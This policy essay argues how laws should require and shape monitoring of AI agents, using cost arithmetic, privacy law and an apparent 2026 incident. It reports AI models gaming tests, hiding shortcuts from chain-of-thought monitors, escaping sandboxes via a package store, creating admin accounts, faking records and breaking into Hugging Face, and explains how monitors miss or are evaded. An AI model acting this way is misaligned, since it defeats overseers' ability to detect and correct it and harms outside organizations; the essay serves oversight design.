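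Routine monitoring should cost far less. Suppose a session contains 100,000 tokens and an AI monitor costs $1 per million tokens. Reading one session costs 10 cents, so reading a million sessions a day costs $100,000 a day. If a cheap screen flags 1% of sessions and sends only those to the AI monitor, the monitor's part of the bill drops to $1,000 a day. However, the monitor cannot catch a harmful session that the screen does not flag.

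### Ten harmful sessions in a million

Harmful sessions are rare, so even an accurate monitor is hard to use. For example, a large provider or deployer might run a million agent sessions a day, 10 of them harmful. Its monitor might have 90% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1%, which is within the range Anthropic measured for its filters.

The monitor catches 9 of the 10 harmful sessions. It also flags 0.1% of the other 999,990, or about 1,000 harmless ones. Fewer than 1 alert in 100 is real:

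9 / (9 + 1,000) ≈ 0.9%

If a person needs ten minutes to review each alert, the false alerts alone would take 167 hours a day, or about 21 eight-hour shifts. Most of those reviewers would see no real cases during their shift, and the 9 real alerts would get the same hurried review as the false ones.

If another AI model examined each alert more closely before a person saw it, clearing 98% of the false ones and keeping 90% of the real ones, people would have to check only 2% of the false alerts but would not see 10% of the real ones.

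| | First monitor alone | With a second review |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful sessions flagged | 9 | About 8 |
| Harmless sessions flagged | About 1,000 | About 20 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 0.9% | 29% |
| Time for people to review them | About 21 shifts | Under 5 hours |

One person can now review all the alerts, and more than a quarter of them are real cases. Overall recall has dropped from 90% to 81%, so the organization misses one more harmful session a day. That is almost certainly a good trade, because the reviewer can pay attention to the eight real cases that remain, whereas nine would be easy to miss among 1,000 alerts.

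OpenAI's current system, described in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), has a layer of probes, a model that reviews sessions, an agent that investigates, a further automated investigation and finally a human response.

The benefit depends on the second reviewer making different mistakes from the first. If both are the same model reading the same text, an excuse that gets past the first may also get past the second, and the second may repeat the first's false alarms. OpenAI staff say that several monitors, including older models, read each internal coding session, which should help. Before relying on the 98% figure or any like it, a company needs to measure both stages together on its own traffic.

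A legal minimum for recall could backfire. By the same arithmetic, raising recall from 90% to 99% would catch about one more harmful session a day, while cutting the false positive rate from 0.1% to 0.01% would remove 900 false alarms a day. But the easiest way to raise recall is to make the monitor flag more sessions, which adds false alarms, and a company facing a fine for low recall would do that. Banks already file unnecessary reports for much the same reason.

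A legal maximum for false positives would also be hard to set, because the rate an organization can handle depends on how many alerts it produces and how many people can review them. If the furniture maker's agent makes 40 payments a week, a rate of 0.1% per payment produces about two false alarms a year, and a clerk can phone the supplier about each one. The organization with a million sessions would need a whole department to review the alerts from the same monitor.

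The number of harmful sessions also varies. If a thief sends the same doctored invoice to thousands of customers, a provider might have 5,000 harmful sessions in one day instead of 10. If the monitor recognized the trick as often as usual, it would raise 4,500 real alerts and about 1,000 false ones. The staff would be overwhelmed, even though most alerts would be correct. Software that groups similar alerts would combine thousands of them into one case that a reviewer could understand in a few minutes.

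### Reading the chain of thought

The best reason to let a monitor read an agent's chain of thought is that actions are often ambiguous. An agent that deletes a test from a program may be tidying up or hiding a failure, and its written reasoning may show which it is doing.

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI found that a model they were training on programming tasks had learned to pass the tests without solving the problems. A monitor that read only the model's actions caught 60% of two common forms of this cheating, while one that could also read its chain of thought caught 95%.

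Few other design choices could help a monitor as much as letting it read the model's written reasoning. But this works only as long as the model writes down what it is doing, and nothing guarantees that it will. Developers train models by rewarding some results and penalizing others. If the penalties apply to the written reasoning, the model can reduce them either by behaving better or by writing less about its bad behavior.

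Google found an example in its records of a small training run that was not part of any released model. A penalty meant to discourage shortcuts had accidentally been applied to the model's chain of thought. Over the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, but signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4% (Google, *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in Cheng, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026).

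Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts in a batch of work at the start, and the number rose by the same 26%, to 126. Shortcuts the model mentioned would have fallen from 89 to about 80, so anyone who judged it by its admissions would have thought it was improving, while unmentioned shortcuts rose from 11 to about 46. A monitor that relied on those admissions could have caught at most 89% of shortcuts at the start and 64% at the end.

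The run was small, and signs of a shortcut don't prove that the model took one. But in a comparable Google run without the penalty, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate, so the penalty is the most likely cause. Baker and colleagues had also produced the effect on purpose by penalizing a model for reasoning about cheating. The model kept cheating but stopped saying so. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the accidental run as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

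Leaving the reasoning alone may not be enough. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* (2025) shows in simple experiments that penalizing a model only for using a certain word in its answer can also change its reasoning. Developers would find this harder to avoid, since they can hardly train a model without judging its answers.

Anthropic has also trained against its models' chain of thought by accident, more than once. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that such mistakes make it harder to know how well current models behave. A model might misbehave without leaving any sign in its reasoning, or its reasoning might make deliberate misbehavior look like an honest error. Later models could inherit the habit if developers train them on the earlier models' reasoning. Redwood also notes that the damage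 to Anthropic's own risk assessment was limited, because that assessment doesn't depend much on reading the chain of thought.

The chain of thought can become less useful for monitoring from one model to the next, even without a known accident. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's documentation, which reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra compared with earlier models. Cheng points out that an older Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, is better than any current model at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the test for this ability didn't exist yet.

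A deployer's monitor can get worse even if the deployer doesn't change it. If the furniture maker's provider moves the invoice agent to a new model, a monitor that had 95% recall might have much less, and the deployer would see no difference on the screen. Providers should have to tell deployers when a new model's reasoning is harder to monitor, and whether training has penalized that reasoning. Deployers should have to repeat their tests after a change of model. For serious harms, they should also use checks that don't depend on the chain of thought, such as a check on payments, which works the same way whatever the model writes.

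### Three ways to write the requirement

A legislature could require organizations to install a monitor, to use one that reaches a stated level of recall, or to justify their choice of monitor based on the agent's risks.

| Requirement | What an inspector can check now | How a company could comply and still miss most harm |
|---|---|---|
| Install a monitor | Whether the monitor exists and is switched on | Leave it on default settings and ignore the alerts |
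| Reach a stated recall | The score on a particular set of test cases | Tune the monitor to the test cases |
| Justify the design by risk | Whether the reasons and the evidence hold up | Write a persuasive document about a weak monitor |

A duty to install a monitor is the easiest requirement to understand and enforce, and it would at least affect companies that now have none. But TD Bank would have met it even with most of its transaction volume unmonitored. The duty is defensible only as a minimum, and only if companies must also report what share of their agents' work the monitor covers.

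Requiring a stated recall looks more attractive because it regulates results, lets companies choose their own technology and gives a court a clear threshold. It would be the best choice if monitors for agents could be tested in a standard way, as laboratories test smoke alarms with standard smoke.

Recall is hard to measure on real traffic because doing so requires knowing which harmful sessions the monitor missed. In the example of a million sessions, the first monitor misses one harmful session a day among the roughly 999,000 it doesn't flag. If reviewers read a random 10,000 of those at ten minutes each, they would need more than 200 shifts and have about a 1% chance of finding the missed session.

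Companies therefore have to test monitors on cases they already know to be harmful. They can replay recorded incidents or invent new cases. OpenAI does both, and it tested its session-pausing monitor by replaying a small set of internal cases in which a model had misbehaved. Such tests are useful, but small ones are imprecise. If a monitor catches 90 out of 100 test cases, its true recall on similar cases could plausibly be between about 82% and 95%. With tests of that size, many monitors would pass or fail a legal threshold of 90% by luck.

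Larger tests would make recall estimates more precise, but the results would still depend on which cases were chosen. The same model attacked outsiders at very different rates in different simulations, and a monitor's recall is likely to vary just as much with the kind of harm. Chu found no benchmark for harms that build up across sessions, so any recall figure for them would be a guess. AISI's *Technical primer* (December 2, 2026) says that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood, and that some of the most useful ones may get worse as AI develops. A general recall figure written into law now would therefore have little evidence to support it.

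The exception is events so well defined that software can recognize every one, such as a payment to a bank account that changed in the past 30 days, the creation of a new administrator or the deletion of a backup. A regulation can reasonably require complete detection of these events, because a fixed rule in the payment or access software either covers them or doesn't, and an inspector can test it in an afternoon. Most such events will be innocent, so this requires checking certain actions rather than detecting harm, but it would have caught the furniture maker's theft.

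Anything less well defined needs the third form of requirement, in which the organization explains why its monitoring suits the risk. The US grid standard, for example, requires utilities to choose their data feeds using a risk-based rationale. For agents, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, propose claims about monitoring that an AI developer should be able to support with evidence. For example, the developer should be able to show that its monitors cover every setting in which it uses its models internally, that they would detect an agent operating outside its authority, and that they can be trusted. monika_j and Hobbhahn have large AI laboratories in mind and want independent evaluators inside the company to examine the claims.

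A simpler version could apply to any deployer whose agents have risky powers. The deployer would have to list the harms an agent could cause with its permissions, name the monitor that should catch each one, and give evidence that the monitor catches it. The deployer would also have to state which harms it doesn't expect to catch and explain what limits the damage from them.

Critics can fairly object that this rewards good writing. A large company can hire a consultant to defend a poor monitor, and an inspector with a stack of such documents may not notice. The grid standard has the same weakness. The answer is to require some numbers along with the reasons:

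- the share of all agent sessions that the monitor reads, with a list of those left out
- the results on known harmful cases, for each kind of harm, with the number of cases
- the number of alerts in an ordinary month, how many were real, and how many people reviewed them
- the date of the last test and the model that the agent was using at the time

These numbers need not reach any fixed level. They are meant to let someone outside the company, such as an inspector or an insurer, see a problem that the text does not make clear. A company that tested its monitor on eight cases, or last tested it two models ago, would have to disclose that.

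Smaller firms will object to the work, but many of them should have very little to do. A bicycle shop with hard limits on the refunds its agent can issue has already capped the damage and needs no AI monitor. A firm that buys a provider's monitoring service could use the provider's test results and add only tests specific to the permissions its own agents have.

The furniture maker's version might fit on a page. The company's payment software holds every payment to a recently changed account until a clerk has phoned the supplier. The provider's AI monitor reads the remaining traces. In a test, it flagged 46 of 50 invoices that contained hidden instructions. Neither check would reliably catch an invoice for undelivered timber that the warehouse had recorded as delivered, so the company caps daily payments at €60,000.

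If a regulator collected such pages from thousands of companies, it would learn within a few years which monitors catch which harms, and how quickly their performance changes when models change. It could then use that evidence to set a minimum recall for the harms where results were stable.

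## Requiring a response to alerts

Monitoring cannot prevent harm if the people who receive an alert let the agent continue. On June 27, 2026, OpenAI's staff let an agent continue after an alert, two weeks before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. A monitoring rule must therefore specify who has to act on an alert, how quickly, who may stop the agent and whom the organization has to tell.

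### Eight weeks of signals at OpenAI

In the spring of 2026 OpenAI was training research models that it did not plan to release. Many training tasks gave the agents no internet access and no way to contact one another. The agents could still download software from an internal package store, and on May 12 one left a note there asking for a missing file. Others began leaving notes too, and the store became an improvised message board. By May 26 agents had also reached the internet through it.

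The table shows what people noticed from then on and what they did about it, mostly according to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026.

| Date | Signal | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using the message board, and agents on the internet without permission | The team's observation does not reach the leaders in charge of incident response |
| June 27 | A security tool flags suspicious activity, which responders trace to agents taking a hacking test | On-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
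| July 5 | The package store has crashed under the agents' traffic, and responders find that an intruder has administrator control of it | OpenAI rebuilds the store, revokes the agents' logins and resumes testing on July 7 |
| July 10–13 | Agents find exposed Hugging Face logins, break in and spread through its servers | OpenAI doesn't notice, but Hugging Face detects the intruder and locks it out |
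| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses an attack by unidentified AI agents | OpenAI asks the next day, as a customer, whether the attack affected its own data |
| July 19 | A security tool flags unusual activity by accounts linked to the package store | Staff begin stopping the test five and a half hours later |
| July 20 | OpenAI finds Hugging Face logins among files its agents had saved | The two companies compare evidence and make the connection, which OpenAI announces on July 21 |

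The hacking test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents stuck on those 198 tasks wrote most of the posts on the message board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with Redwood Research, found that about 700 agents joined the attack. They had already worked out how to produce the test's answers without solving the tasks. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they expected it to reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's scorer did not check for cheating, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

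OpenAI's decision to resume on July 7 deserves as much attention as its decision not to stop on June 27. Rebuilding the store had erased the message board only as a side effect, because the leaders handling the incident didn't know the board existed or why it mattered. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC on July 8, about three hours after the earliest new run METR examined.

Hugging Face did better, though it was also slow. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that AI software that sorts the company's security alerts led to the discovery by connecting several of them. But the alerts were rated too low in severity during the attack, so nobody connected them in time, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, which summarizes the company's later report. The intruders did most of their work over a weekend.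 Hugging Face has since arranged for serious alerts to page someone within minutes on any day of the week. OpenAI's three alerts also came on weekends (Saturday, June 27, and Sundays, July 5 and July 19).

### Evidence for both sides

The incident supports monitoring because it happened during the kind of testing that is supposed to make models safe. OpenAI had switched off its production safeguards to measure how well the models could hack. The monitors that read agents' chains of thought were also off, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). When OpenAI later repeated the test with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software, the tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than 100-fold in some cases. OpenAI was therefore monitoring its agents least closely when they were most dangerous. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most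 of the damage, so a rule that takes effect at release would not have covered it.

People who favor testing can answer that a test did reveal the danger before any customer had the research model. Closer study of the model during training might have revealed it even earlier. OpenAI later reviewed its training records and found that the model had increasingly probed off-limits systems, and that training had sometimes rewarded this. Someone who had reviewed those records in June could have seen the behavior developing.

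The incident also gives skeptics of a monitoring mandate a good argument, because a rule that required only logs and alerts would have done little to change the decision to let the test continue. On June 27 OpenAI could have shown an inspector its logs, security alerts and on-call staff, and the inspector might well have been satisfied. Logs were valuable later, when Hugging Face used its own to reconstruct about 17,600 actions and METR relied on OpenAI's transcripts.

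OpenAI's technical report gives no reason for that decision. It says early signals "could have triggered an earlier response," while the company's blog post of the same day says they should have. METR can't explain the decision either, because its agreement with OpenAI did not cover the company's response or the effectiveness of its safeguards. No outsider has therefore publicly examined the company's response, which is the part of the incident that would be most instructive for someone drafting a rule.

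### Would OpenAI's present monitoring have caught it?

OpenAI says the chain-of-thought monitoring it now uses would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents made little effort to hide their reasoning, so even a fairly simple monitor could have flagged it. One agent wrote that using a leaked login on an outside company's system was "arguably unauthorized" and then considered the benefits.

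The claim is still weaker than it sounds, because OpenAI ran its monitors on an incident it already understood. OpenAI also says that, for its review, it improved the monitors' ability to catch the kinds of behavior involved. If the deployed system includes those improvements, OpenAI partly tested it on behavior it had already improved the system to catch. OpenAI does not say how many false alarms the same settings would produce in ordinary research, and METR did not check the claim.

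A page "more than a day" before the first breach of Hugging Face could have come too late for another victim, an organization that ran an application on Modal, a cloud service. The agents took over that application and first ran their own commands there about 44 hours before that breach.

The largest uncertainty is what staff would have done after an alert. OpenAI claims that the monitor would have paged someone, but on June 27 people investigated an alert, correctly traced it to the agents and left them running. The monitor's result makes it likely that it would recognize a similar attack by agents that reason as openly, but provides little evidence about other kinds of attack or whether staff would have acted. A company could provide better evidence of how its staff would respond by staging an unannounced incident and timing how long they take to stop the agent.

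### Writing a duty to respond

OpenAI's new procedure is a useful starting point for a rule. Its monitors are supposed to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. The most severe alerts page people at any hour, who can end the experiment themselves. If they can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

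Those limits could have made a difference on July 19. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping the test at 17:37. Agents read 956 passwords and other secrets at 14:43, and by 15:59 they controlled one of the machines their test environment ran on. Under the new procedure, the notice would have gone out by 12:33 and the pause would have been due by 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before the agents read the secrets.

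The default response to an alert matters more than how quickly staff must respond. On June 27 the staff considered whether they needed to stop the test. The new procedure requires them to stop a test unless they can show that the alert is false, which they could not have done in June because the alert was true. But this rule applies only to the most severe alerts, and OpenAI decides which alerts qualify. It could have classed the June alert as moderate and let the test continue.

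A rule should therefore define the top level by events an inspector can check, rather than by how dangerous the situation seems to the person on duty. For an organization whose agents have risky powers, the levels might look like this.

| Level | Example | Response | If nobody shows that the alert is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | The invoice agent opens a folder it doesn't need | An employee reviews it within a week | The agent continues |
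| Medium | The invoice agent keeps retrying a payment that the software refused | A named employee reviews it the same working day | A person must approve each payment |
| High | An agent gets past a control meant to contain it, uses a login nobody gave it, alters its own log or enters an outsider's system | The person on call gets a page within 30 minutes, at any hour | Software suspends the agent 30 minutes after the page |

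The late May observation and the June 27 alert would both have been rated high, since the agents had already escaped their limits. The rule should apply the same levels to problems that employees notice and to alerts from software, because people saw the first signs at OpenAI. It should also raise an alert by one level if the alert resembles an earlier one. OpenAI's staff saw parts of the same problem in May, June and July, and Hugging Face had several alerts that looked serious only when combined.

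The person on call should be able to suspend an agent without asking anyone, including the manager whose project depends on it. Restarting the agent should require approval from someone outside the project who has read a short written account of what went wrong and what has changed. If OpenAI had required such an account on July 7, its author would have had a reason to ask what the agents had been doing in the package store. OpenAI says it is now clarifying who may stop a run and who may approve restarting it.

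Automatic suspension is for cases in which the person on call is asleep, busy or unsure. OpenAI is still building this and plans to end tests automatically when nobody answers a page, and eventually to make shutdown fully automatic for severe problems. The suspension system has to run on separate machines with separate logins, because the secrets that agents read on July 19 included credentials for the security tool that had raised the alert.

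Suspension also has to cover what an agent leaves behind. On July 19, agents running a different research model found keys that earlier agents had stored and used them to regain administrator access. OpenAI's responders had to remove 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disable 311 storage areas that agents had used as message boards. If the furniture maker suspends its invoice agent, it should also cancel the agent's bank login and any payments the agent has scheduled.

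A small firm can't keep someone on call all night, but it can automate its response to severe alerts. The furniture maker could have its software suspend the agent as soon as one arrives outside office hours, since payments to suppliers can wait until morning. Large organizations will find this harder, because their agents may be doing urgent work.

An hour is also far too long for harms such as a stolen payment, which have to be prevented by automatic limits, as in stock trading. Time limits for responding suit slower incidents such as the one at Hugging Face, where the agents took about 13 hours to go from one server to controlling several clusters.

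### The cost of stopping an agent by mistake

Most alerts may be false, so a rule that requires suspension will sometimes stop an agent that has done nothing wrong. Whether that is worth it depends on how often the alerts are right. If *p* is the share of alerts that are real, stopping the agent makes sense when

harm prevented > ((1 − *p*) / *p*) × cost of a wrongful stop.

In the earlier example of a million sessions a day, 29% of alerts were real after a second review. At that rate, automatic suspension is worthwhile if a correct stop prevents more than about 2.5 times the harm that a mistaken stop causes. With the first monitor alone, fewer than 1% of alerts were real, and a correct stop would have to prevent about 110 times the harm of a mistaken one. A rule should therefore limit automatic suspension to alerts that have passed a second check, or to events that software can recognize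 with certainty.

The furniture maker has good reason to stop its agent after an alert. If the stop is a mistake, a clerk spends an afternoon paying invoices by hand, but if it is correct, the company saves €14,200. An AI laboratory has even less reason to hesitate, because it can run a test again. Because OpenAI responded slowly, it had to rebuild a compromised cluster and stop work on the research model, and in late August its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold.

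A mistaken stop could do more harm at a hospital. Suppose the hospital's booking agent handles 300 referral letters a day, and each would take a clerk six minutes. Suspending the agent for a day would create 30 hours of work, enough for almost four clerks, and a letter marked "urgent" could wait in the pile. The hospital would do better with a partial stop, in which the agent continues to sort the letters but a person approves each booking. It should also keep a list of urgent patients that staff can use without the agent.

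Stopping an agent could itself be dangerous at a gas company. If an agent that regulates pressure stops while demand is rising, it may leave valves in the wrong position. Before it stops, the agent should hand control to a human operator or to the conventional software it replaced. The company should practice this handover before giving the agent any control, and it should not use the agent unless it can run its network for an hour without one.

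Attackers could also exploit automatic suspension. Someone who learns what triggers a severe alert could shut down a hospital's bookings by sending it documents designed to set one off. Partial stops limit the damage. The rule should also let a named person at a hospital or utility override a suspension, provided they record their reasons and take responsibility for watching the agent. That exception will occasionally let a harmful agent continue, but without it some operators would probably set their alert thresholds so high that the agent never stopped.

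### Reporting incidents to the authorities

After stopping the agent, the organization may have to report what happened. Two European and two American rules cover serious AI incidents, and their differences matter for a case like OpenAI's.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | Unreleased models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A high-risk system causes death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days, but 10 for a death and 2 for critical infrastructure | The national authority where it happened | No |
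| EU code of practice | Similar harms involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days, with 5 for a cybersecurity breach | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Doubtful |
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" involving a frontier model | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or a public safety authority in the 24-hour case | Yes |
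| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as in California | 72 hours | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | Yes |

Article 73 would not have applied to the Hugging Face incident, because a hacking test is not a high-risk use. In practice, the article will matter only once the Act's delayed high-risk rules apply.

The code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, has a more suitable trigger, since the agents caused a serious cybersecurity breach. But the code spells out duties under Article 55 of the Act. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that those duties begin when a provider puts a model on the market, which OpenAI never did with its research model. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part and might bring the incident within the duty, but Europe's right to a report would then depend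 on whether a commercial model was part of the same test.

SB 53, by contrast, covers models that a developer has trained but not released, but it defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring also counts, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents faked some of their records, but METR found that when the agents wrote about doing so, they aimed to fool the automatic scorer rather than people. Lawyers could argue either way about whether this meets the definition, so perhaps none of these rules clearly required OpenAI to report one of the most serious AI incidents so far.

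A better reporting trigger would combine the European focus on security breaches with the American coverage of unreleased models. An organization would have to report when an agent, released or not, gets past a control meant to contain it or enters someone else's system without permission, even if no one has been harmed yet.

The deadline should also start with the alert. Starting it when the company understands the incident rewards companies that are slow to investigate, and for OpenAI that would have been July 20, a week after the attack ended. If the 72 hours had started with the June 27 alert, a report would have been due on June 30, eleven days before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The authority might not have acted in time, but someone senior at OpenAI would have had to read and sign a description of what the agents were doing, and that might have been enough to stop the test.

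Early reports are made before the facts are clear. When OpenAI (2026) first disclosed the incident, it said the models had broken into Hugging Face to get the test's solutions. METR showed a month later that they had done so mainly to get information about the scorer. The first notice should therefore be short, with a fuller report to follow, as the EU code already provides. Requiring reports only for high-level alerts that staff have not shown to be false would help prevent the flood of defensive reports that banks produce.

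Hugging Face reported the attack to the police without knowing whose agents were responsible. A rule should also require an organization to tell the owner of any system its agent has entered as soon as it finds out, as OpenAI did on July 20.

The furniture maker's loss is too small to fall under any of the four rules. For ordinary deployers like it, a report to the provider may be the most useful, because the provider can warn its other customers. A one-page form with the doctored invoice attached would be enough.

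### A federal power to order a shutdown

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would amend the Homeland Security Act of 2002, according to Yona's *Bipartisan Bill Seeks ‘Kill Switch’ for Frontier AI Models After Cyber Incident*. Besides requiring the shutdown capacity and incident reports mentioned earlier, it would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a developer to slow or shut down a system that could cause catastrophic harm. The Secretary would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.

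Developers would also have to preserve forensic records, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports penalties of up to $2 million a day for failing to maintain the switch and up to $20 million a day for disobeying a shutdown order.

The sponsors' best argument comes from June 2026, when the Commerce Department used an export control order against Anthropic's two most powerful models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic had to take them offline. Lieu argues that the government had to improvise with a trade law that gave it no option between inaction and a complete shutdown. The bill would let officials start by slowing a system down, which is better than a shutdown for anyone who depends on it. If a hospital's booking agent had run on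 either model, the order would have stopped it along with every other customer's agent.

The bill would have done little about the Hugging Face incident, however. OpenAI could already have stopped its test on June 27, but its staff chose not to. The government couldn't have ordered a shutdown during the attack either, because OpenAI didn't know its agents were responsible until a week after the attack ended. The announcement from Lieu's office also refers to deployed models going rogue, so the bill might not cover an internal research model.

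The shutdown power is better suited to a developer that knows about a danger and refuses to act, or whose model is causing harm in many places at once. It would complement a duty on organizations to respond to their own alerts, but couldn't replace it. On August 6 Lieu said Congress needed to pass the bill this year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026)). The bill, like the Stop Rogue AI Act, will lapse if this Congress ends without passing it.

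## Limiting what monitoring exposes

A monitor that reads an agent's trace also reads whatever employees, customers and other companies wrote to the agent. Suppose a clinic in Hamburg uses an agent to answer its mail, and the agent produces this trace while handling a message from a patient.

| Event | What the trace contains | Whom it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Load standing instructions | The manager's order to give later appointments to patients with unpaid bills | The manager |
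| Read the patient's email | The patient is pregnant, wants to stop taking an antidepressant and hasn't told her husband, whom she names | The patient and her husband |
| Open the patient's record | Eleven years of diagnoses and prescriptions | The patient |
| Search the mailbox for her surname | A laboratory's report on another patient with the same surname | The other patient and the laboratory |
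| Ask the receptionist for a free slot | "Dr. Brandt is off sick again, try Thursday" | The doctor and the receptionist |
| Get approval for the reply | The draft, the receptionist's two corrections and the time, 7:42 p.m. | The receptionist |

Suppose a clinic's AI agent replies to an email and does nothing wrong. A monitor would need only the two email addresses to check that the reply didn't go to a stranger, but it would need the full text of the email to find hidden instructions, and the prescriptions to catch dangerous medical advice. The clinic can't remove all the personal data without losing some ability to detect harm.

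### European limits on a mandate

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the clinic needs a legal ground for using personal data. If it monitored voluntarily, it would probably rely on its legitimate interests, weighed against the interests of patients and staff. Staff consent is a poor alternative because regulators doubt that employees can freely refuse their employer. If the law required monitoring, the clinic could rely on legal obligation, which is a firmer ground, but only if that law serves a public interest and is proportionate. Health data needs a further ground, which the drafter should write into the rule so that each clinic doesn't have to find its own.

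The GDPR also limits what the clinic may do with the traces. If the clinic collects them to catch a misbehaving agent, it generally cannot then use them to rank receptionists by speed (purpose limitation). It may collect only the data it needs for its purpose (data minimization) and keep that data only as long as that purpose requires (storage limitation).

In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the EU's highest court annulled a 2006 directive that made phone and internet companies keep records of who contacted whom, when and from where, for six months to two years. The court found that the directive covered practically everyone, including people with no link to crime, and set too few limits on access. Agents' traces also include what people said, which the directive did not cover. A rule that made every company keep every trace would therefore be legally risky, but one limited to agents with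 listed powers, such as moving money, would be much easier to defend.

Employees have separate protections. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled for an engineer whose employer had fired him after reading private messages he sent from a work account. It found that the Romanian courts hadn't properly examined whether the company had warned him how far its monitoring would go, or whether a less intrusive method would have been enough.

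In Germany, an employer needs the agreement of its works council, a body elected by the staff, before it introduces technology that can monitor employees' behavior or performance. The system that records the clinic's traces would qualify, since the traces show when the receptionist worked and what the receptionist corrected. A works council can't block what a statute strictly requires, but it can negotiate whatever the statute leaves open. A rule that lets each company design its own monitoring would leave much to negotiate, so its deadlines should allow time for that.

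### US limits

US federal law is more permissive. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 generally bars anyone from intercepting a message unless one party to it consents. A clinic is a party to the mail it receives and can get its staff's consent through a workplace policy. New York, Connecticut and Delaware require employers to notify staff of electronic monitoring. Federal labor law restricts employers' spying on union organizing, which matters if employees discuss pay in messages that an agent handles.

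Some states go further. California requires everyone in a confidential conversation to consent before someone records it. Hiring an outside company to do the monitoring adds a risk. In *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), a federal judge in California refused to dismiss a lawsuit over Google software that analyzed calls to other companies' customer service lines. The plaintiffs had plausibly argued that Google could use the calls for its own purposes, which could make it an eavesdropper rather than a tool of the company receiving the call. A clinic that hires a monitoring service should therefore make sure the service can't use patients' messages for anything other than monitoring.

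A federal mandate could override such state laws, but Congress should limit the override to the monitoring that the mandate requires. Otherwise a vendor could use it to mine patients' mail for advertising.

### A duty to keep and a duty to delete

Suppose the patient's husband asks the Hamburg clinic to erase everything it holds about him. The GDPR gives him a right to erasure, with an exception for data that another law requires the clinic to keep. The clinic could delete the email from its mailbox, but the trace would still contain a copy.

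A rule that said only "maintain logs" would leave the clinic unsure whether the exception applies to that copy. Article 26 of the EU AI Act doesn't settle this either, because its six-month minimum for high-risk systems applies unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. A better rule would list the fields to keep and how long to keep each one. The clinic could then refuse to erase those fields until their periods ended, and would have to delete the rest.

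Courts can also extend retention without warning. In May 2025, in the lawsuit by *The New York Times* and others, a US judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had deleted. The duty to preserve new data lasted until September. The court later ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. A company that collects traces to monitor its agents therefore can't promise that they will be used only for monitoring.

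### The Consolidated Audit Trail

The US stock market is the best-documented case of a regulator collecting everyone's activity in one place. On May 6, 2010, share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes, and regulators needed almost five months to publish an explanation. They had to combine records in different formats from many exchanges and brokers. The SEC proposed a single database, the Consolidated Audit Trail, in May 2010 and adopted the rule requiring it in 2012. The exchanges reported that they had fully implemented it in July 2024.

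The database records each order's path from the customer through brokers and exchanges to its execution or cancellation. An older system recorded only completed trades, so it was of little use against spoofing, in which a trader places orders and cancels them to move the price. A spoofer can also place false orders through one broker and profit through another, so that neither broker sees the whole scheme. The new database can link the spoofer's accounts at the two brokers.

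The Consolidated Audit Trail cost far more than planned, and the companies in the market that paid for it had good reason to complain. The SEC had estimated that it would cost $55.8 million a year to run, but the first budget for 2025 was more than $248 million, according to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026). Under the 2016 plan, the database was expected to take in about 14.6 trillion records a year, but it took in 154 trillion events in 2024.

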